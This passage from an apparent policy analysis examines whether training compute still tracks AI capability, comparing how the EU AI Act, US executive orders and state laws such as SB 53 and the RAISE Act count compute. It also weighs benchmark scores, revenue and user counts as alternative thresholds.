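There is less evidence from larger runs. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's 2026 report on its Muse Spark model, where training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates performance over a hundredfold increase in compute, using Elo scores, a rating best known from chess. But it covers more conventional reinforcement learning, not language model training.

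Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more often. When Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But in 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found that strategy. If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model use its existing abilities more often, low pretraining compute would remain a useful sign that a model is not among the most capable.

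### Learning from other models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the classic form, the student learns from the teacher's scores for every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that comes next in the text. Developers also train models on text written by other models, a common kind of synthetic data.

Epoch AI points out that distillation uses compute to train the teacher model, run it and train the student model. Rules usually count only the student's training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten, and neither the executive order nor the AI Act addresses them explicitly. A developer could train a teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a student trained with 2 × 10^24. Whether the developer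 then has any duties for the teacher depends on how closely regulators check models that never reach the market.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student model whose teacher passed the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option is easier to justify because it doesn't require an estimate of how much compute distillation saves. But it would also cover very small students that had learned little, and it requires the developer to know the teacher's training compute, which it often can't if another company built the teacher.

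A reasoning model's own training compute can exclude much of the compute that contributed to its abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP of reinforcement learning, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1%. Both scored impressively, but both had first been trained on worked solutions written by other reasoning models, o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The reinforcement learning figures exclude whatever compute OpenAI and DeepSeek used to develop those models. Some models without reasoning training of their own may also have benefited from reasoning models' output. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* takes the strong maths results of Grok 3's non-reasoning version as a sign that xAI trained it on such output.

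Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as was budgeted for pretraining. The AI Act counts this compute, but the executive order didn't. Models can now generate more than training text, and Kimi K2's developer used them to create whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules. Other models, called reward models, grade answers during reinforcement learning when no simple program can. Epoch AI thinks current rules don't count the compute reward models use, though a regulator could argue that the broad wording of the AI Act's Recital 111 includes it.

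### Computing for longer on each question

A model trained at the Chinchilla ratio with 10^25 FLOP uses about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP for every token it generates. If it generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, it uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would for the answer alone, but its training compute stays the same. *Scaling inference* gives the early example of o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

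A developer can also let a model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability R, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − R)^N

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer, for instance by running tests on a program. The share of problems solved also rises more slowly than this calculation suggests, because the model almost never succeeds on some of them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the original Qwen model succeeded on 3.8% of attempts at a set of puzzles called BoxNet, but it solved only 34% of the puzzles when given 1,024 attempts at each. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, it would have solved practically every one.

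Reinforcement learning raised those figures to 9.9% and 51%. On the maths competition AIME 2024, it improved the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 1,024 attempts. So the gains from longer computation and reinforcement learning don't simply add together.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute can be replaced by compute spent when a model is used. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at that stage usually lets a model match one trained with about 100 times as much compute, after which most abilities level off. In maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more can match 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. These estimates come from a 2023 analysis and from experiments, published between 2022 and 2024, in which models made repeated attempts at a problem, so they may not apply to models trained to reason.

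None of the three laws counts this computation, and Pistillo and Villalobos recommend including it. They would treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as one trained with 10^26 if its developer ran it at a thousand times the usual compute per request. They acknowledge that the cost of each request would discourage developers from using this extra compute to avoid regulation. Under their proposal, a model's legal status could also change after release without any change to the model, because users can often choose how long it works or run it many times.

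### Should the total include post-training?

The executive order and the AI Act treat these kinds of compute differently.

| Compute spent on | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Unclear | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Not counted | Counted |
| Training the student in distillation | Counted | Counted |
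| Training the teacher | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Training and running reward models | Not addressed | Not named, but arguably included |
| Answering users | Not counted | Not counted |

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, because the scaling laws give no empirical basis for including anything else and because fine-tuning used little compute when they wrote. In the cases they knew, apart from a small robotics model, fine-tuning used at most about 14% as much compute as pretraining. They also argued that measuring fine-tuning compute each time would be impractical, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

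They are still right that no established law describes the combined total. The laws for reinforcement learning start from a given pretrained model, and they don't establish how many pretraining operations one operation of reinforcement learning is equivalent to. But for a reasoning model, leaving post-training out of the total has no better empirical basis, since the pretraining laws don't predict how much the model will gain from post-training.

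The argument from size is weaker now than it was. It would have held for o1, but not for a later model with 10 or 100 times as much reasoning training. The practical objection is still strong for the thousands of companies that adapt a model after its release, but much weaker for the original developer, which plans and records a large reinforcement learning run much as it does pretraining.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise in which fine-tuning counts only if it uses more than 15% as much compute as the original training. They chose that figure because, under the Chinchilla law, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. But the rule applies a law about pretraining to a different kind of training, and it would probably have left out o1's reasoning training, which used less than 10% as much compute as the original training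 and brought a very large gain.

Given current practice, the EU's broader count is the better choice. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning would pass the European threshold, but not if only pretraining counted. The broader count measures the whole training effort and makes it harder to avoid the rules by moving compute from one stage to another. Two models with the same total can still differ in ability.

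### Testing the proxy without the numbers

Developers don't publish training compute figures for most of the leading models of 2026, so outsiders can't properly test how well compute still tracks capability. A study limited to models with published figures leaves out many of the best ones. Including the others requires estimates, some of which are based partly on how capable the model is. Epoch AI, for example, used DeepSeek-R1 as a guide to o1's reasoning compute partly because the two had similar benchmark scores. If researchers estimated compute that way, a correlation between compute and capability would be partly circular.

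Estimates of the compute used for reinforcement learning can differ widely, even for a fairly open developer. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 models at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues say R1-Zero's took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which they put at 3.75% of pretraining. The H800 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in its fastest relevant format, so Epoch AI's figure would require the chips to run at 83% of their peak speed for all 100,000 hours. Language models usually achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed, so the 3.75% estimate is more plausible.

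The lack of data also makes forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute had become too large to keep growing without raising the total. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders can't confirm the prediction without compute figures for both models.

The European Commission is better placed to test the proxy, since providers must notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But it would need more than a single total for each model. It would need separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, along with the compute used to produce each benchmark answer.

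## What could identify highly capable models better than training compute?

A regulator could adjust the count of training operations for better methods, look at the developer or the users, or test the model itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the study that Governor Newsom announced when he vetoed SB 1047, compares the kinds of threshold a law could use. Its default advice is to match the measure to the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare startups could use revenue, for instance, and a law against misuse could use tests of the relevant skill.

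They also ask when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The last question matters because a company tends to ignore a rule if it alone decides whether the rule applies to it. They think this happened with an earlier New York policy on AI.

The table compares the main candidates as ways of finding highly capable models.

| Measure | Does it track capability? | Known before training ends? | Can developers game it? |
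|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, over large differences | Yes | By moving work to stages the rule leaves out |
| Effective compute | Better, if the adjustment is right | Only with an estimated adjustment | By understating how good their methods are |
| Benchmark score | Well, for general ability | Only as a forecast | By underperforming, though a regulator can repeat the test |
| Revenue or spending | Weakly | Yes | With difficulty |
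| Number of users | Weakly | No | By releasing the model openly, so that nobody can count them |
| Test of a dangerous skill | Directly, but only for that skill | Partly, from tests during training | By underperforming |

### Adjusting compute for better methods

A threshold in effective compute would require multiplying each run's operations by a factor G to account for efficiency gains since a base year, but nobody knows G. The Epoch AI analysis of algorithmic progress gave an 80% chance that the yearly gain is between 2-fold and 50-fold, which compounds over three years to a factor between 8 and 125,000. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could therefore count as anything from 8 × 10^25 to more than 10^30 FLOP by the standards of 2023.

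Multiplying every training run's compute by a single official factor G would have the same effect as dividing the threshold by G, and it would not change the ranking of models released in the same year. To rank GPT-5 above Grok 4, in line with their test scores, a regulator would have to give GPT-5 a factor more than five times as large as Grok 4's.

A regulator could set a factor for each developer by having the developer train small models with its own methods and with a standard recipe, then comparing how much compute the two approaches need to reach the same loss. That would be a sound use of scaling laws, but the result might not hold for large models, because some methods help more at larger scales. Loss also wouldn't reflect most of what post-training adds, and a developer could submit a worse recipe than the one it uses. The performance test in the first version of SB 1047 avoided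 this calculation.

### A score with a reference model

The most detailed proposal for measuring capability itself comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It works in five steps:

1. Run the same benchmarks on many models. The example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems, and HumanEval, which tests programming.
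2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by its spread.
3. Find the weighted combination of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.
4. Turn the weights into a formula that anyone can apply to a new model.
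5. Choose a reference model and make its score the cut-off.

With benchmark scores written as fractions, the formula is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks. These combine to 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached the cut-off. Mistral Large missed it with 0.94 and would have passed with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA.

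The statistics don't determine where the cut-off should be. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o as the reference model arbitrary and leave the actual cut-off to the regulator. If they had used o1-preview, which is in the same table, only two models would have qualified. The benchmark weights matter less than the cut-off. Each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% on the common scale, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking, and they offer a version of that as a simpler option.

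The score and the FLOP count classify some well-known models differently. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the EU's compute threshold but scored 0.52, below the cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the threshold but scored 1.83, above the cut-off. If the EU wants to identify the most advanced models, as the AI Act's definition implies, compute misclassified both models and the score classified them correctly.

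### What the method takes from scaling laws

Hobbhahn and colleagues base their method on the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, but leave compute out of their formula. The method relies only on the finding that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so it would still work if those scores were no longer linked to compute. They see this as an advantage, because benchmark scores, unlike FLOP counts, reflect the quality of the training data.

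In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, the first component explains 69% of the variation, compared with nearly 80% in the original study. Some of the data are also clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as solving 73% of the hardest MATH problems, about the same as o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept with many known failures.

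They also tested how stable the ranking is. Leaving out any one benchmark reversed the order of only about 4% of the pairs of models. This shows that the calculation is stable, but not that the scores are right, because the tests reuse the same data. Even a few reversals close to the cut-off could change which models the law covers.

DeepSeek-R1's result points to a harder problem, which is that the proposed test procedure fixes the prompt style, the randomness setting and the number of runs, but not how many tokens a model may write. A reasoning model's score depends heavily on that limit, so a legal test would have to specify it. Otherwise a developer could lower its model's score by setting a tight limit, and nobody could easily prove that it had done so on purpose.

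Hobbhahn and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance. They would forbid training on the test questions, and if a regulator got a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result would replace the developer's. They also expect a poor score to put off customers, but that deterrent is weaker for a model that a company keeps for its own use. Benchmarking still has an advantage over compute, since a regulator with access to the model can repeat a benchmark but not a training run.

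To save money, most models would take only part of the test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would stop there, and one that scored below 40% on GPQA or 45% on MATH would stop at the next stage. These thresholds are illustrative, but under any such sequence, testing would end early for a specialised model, such as one trained to design toxins. The proposal isn't meant to catch such a model, because it covers general capability and doesn't address systemic risk.

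The proposal's main weakness compared with compute is that its formula requires benchmark results, which a developer can only forecast before training the model. Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between models over time. HumanEval may already have stopped doing so for the leading models by May 2025, and the paper recommends revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

### Revenue, spending and users

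A company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts a training run and can't easily hide that figure. But revenue is a better indicator of which rules a company can afford to comply with than of what its models can do. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. Such measures could miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and include large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Measuring spending on AI development would avoid including those large firms, but a developer with better methods can still build more capable models than a rival that spends more.

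The number of users, which European officials call a model's reach, measures how many people a failure could affect. Annex XIII of the AI Act already lists it and uses 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one test of a model's impact on the market. For comparison, the EU's rules for very large online platforms begin at 45 million monthly users. Reach suits harms that grow with use, such as a biased model that many employers rely on for hiring. It is a poor way to find a model that could help build a biological weapon, because one user may be enough. Reach can also be measured only after release, which is too late, and the developer of an openly released model may never learn how many people use it.

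### Testing for the danger itself

Bommasani and colleagues find tests of dangerous skills promising because they measure what a law against misuse is meant to address, but they say nobody has settled which tests are trustworthy enough. The US government has since tried this approach for cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, orders several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities in AI models and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies had until 1 August to define the term. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure.

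The order gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, rather than relying on the benchmark alone. Participation is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly creates no power to require a licence, so a developer that doesn't want an unreleased model assessed can decline to take part.

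Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it. But it also prevents developers from checking their own models and outside researchers from judging how good the test is. Since the order covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

### What the states chose

State legislatures continued to use training compute thresholds. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that use nearly the same definitions. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, starts from the same number of training operations.

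| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on compute for such models (the only developers with duties) |
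| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue of $50 million and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, with a further tier above that |

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the total, along with that used for the original training run. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model with the intention of passing the threshold, so the developer can know in advance whether it will be covered. Every covered developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow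 it.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally went further, including models distilled from a covered model if they had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, this clause would have applied to models trained with as few as about 7 × 10^24 operations. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, drops the clause. It also replaces the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). A company that has spent billions on training but has little revenue would therefore escape the heavier duties.

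The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) repeats California's definitions almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely tracks them. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit checks whether a large developer has followed the rules and doesn't change how the law selects models.

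The same 10^26 figure appears in the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The spending figures in the table come from a commentary, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to act if smaller models became dangerous. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

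### Compute without the argument

California and New York kept the compute threshold from the 2023 executive order but not advocates' scaling-law argument for it. The findings at the start of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't mention computing power. California's legislature wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

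Bommasani and colleagues recommended a similar role for compute. They wrote that it should not be used alone and works best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. They were worried about efficiency gains, the shift towards inference compute, and the difficulty of counting the compute used for distillation and synthetic data. A filter normally leads to a closer look at the model, but the next test in the state laws is the developer's revenue. Large developers must then define the dangerous capabilities they will test for and assess their own models against them. A smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has no such duty.

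The threshold may also be too high for a first filter. If the rough estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's 2025 flagship was below the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was below it by a factor of 26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations so far, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The states could therefore have set a lower threshold without giving officials much more work, though this would have covered some weaker models.

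SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year from 2027 whether to change the law's definitions so that they still apply to the frontier. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Bommasani and colleagues raised much the same practical questions. Compute does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third. These criteria don't include how closely the measure tracks capability, but the department must also take account of the scientific literature, where compute does much worse.

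Executive Order 14409 is the only one of these measures that does not use compute, which is possible because developers choose which models to submit. A compulsory version would have to specify who must take the test before anyone knew the results. Training compute could still be used to decide that, with a benchmark score to identify capable models below the compute threshold.
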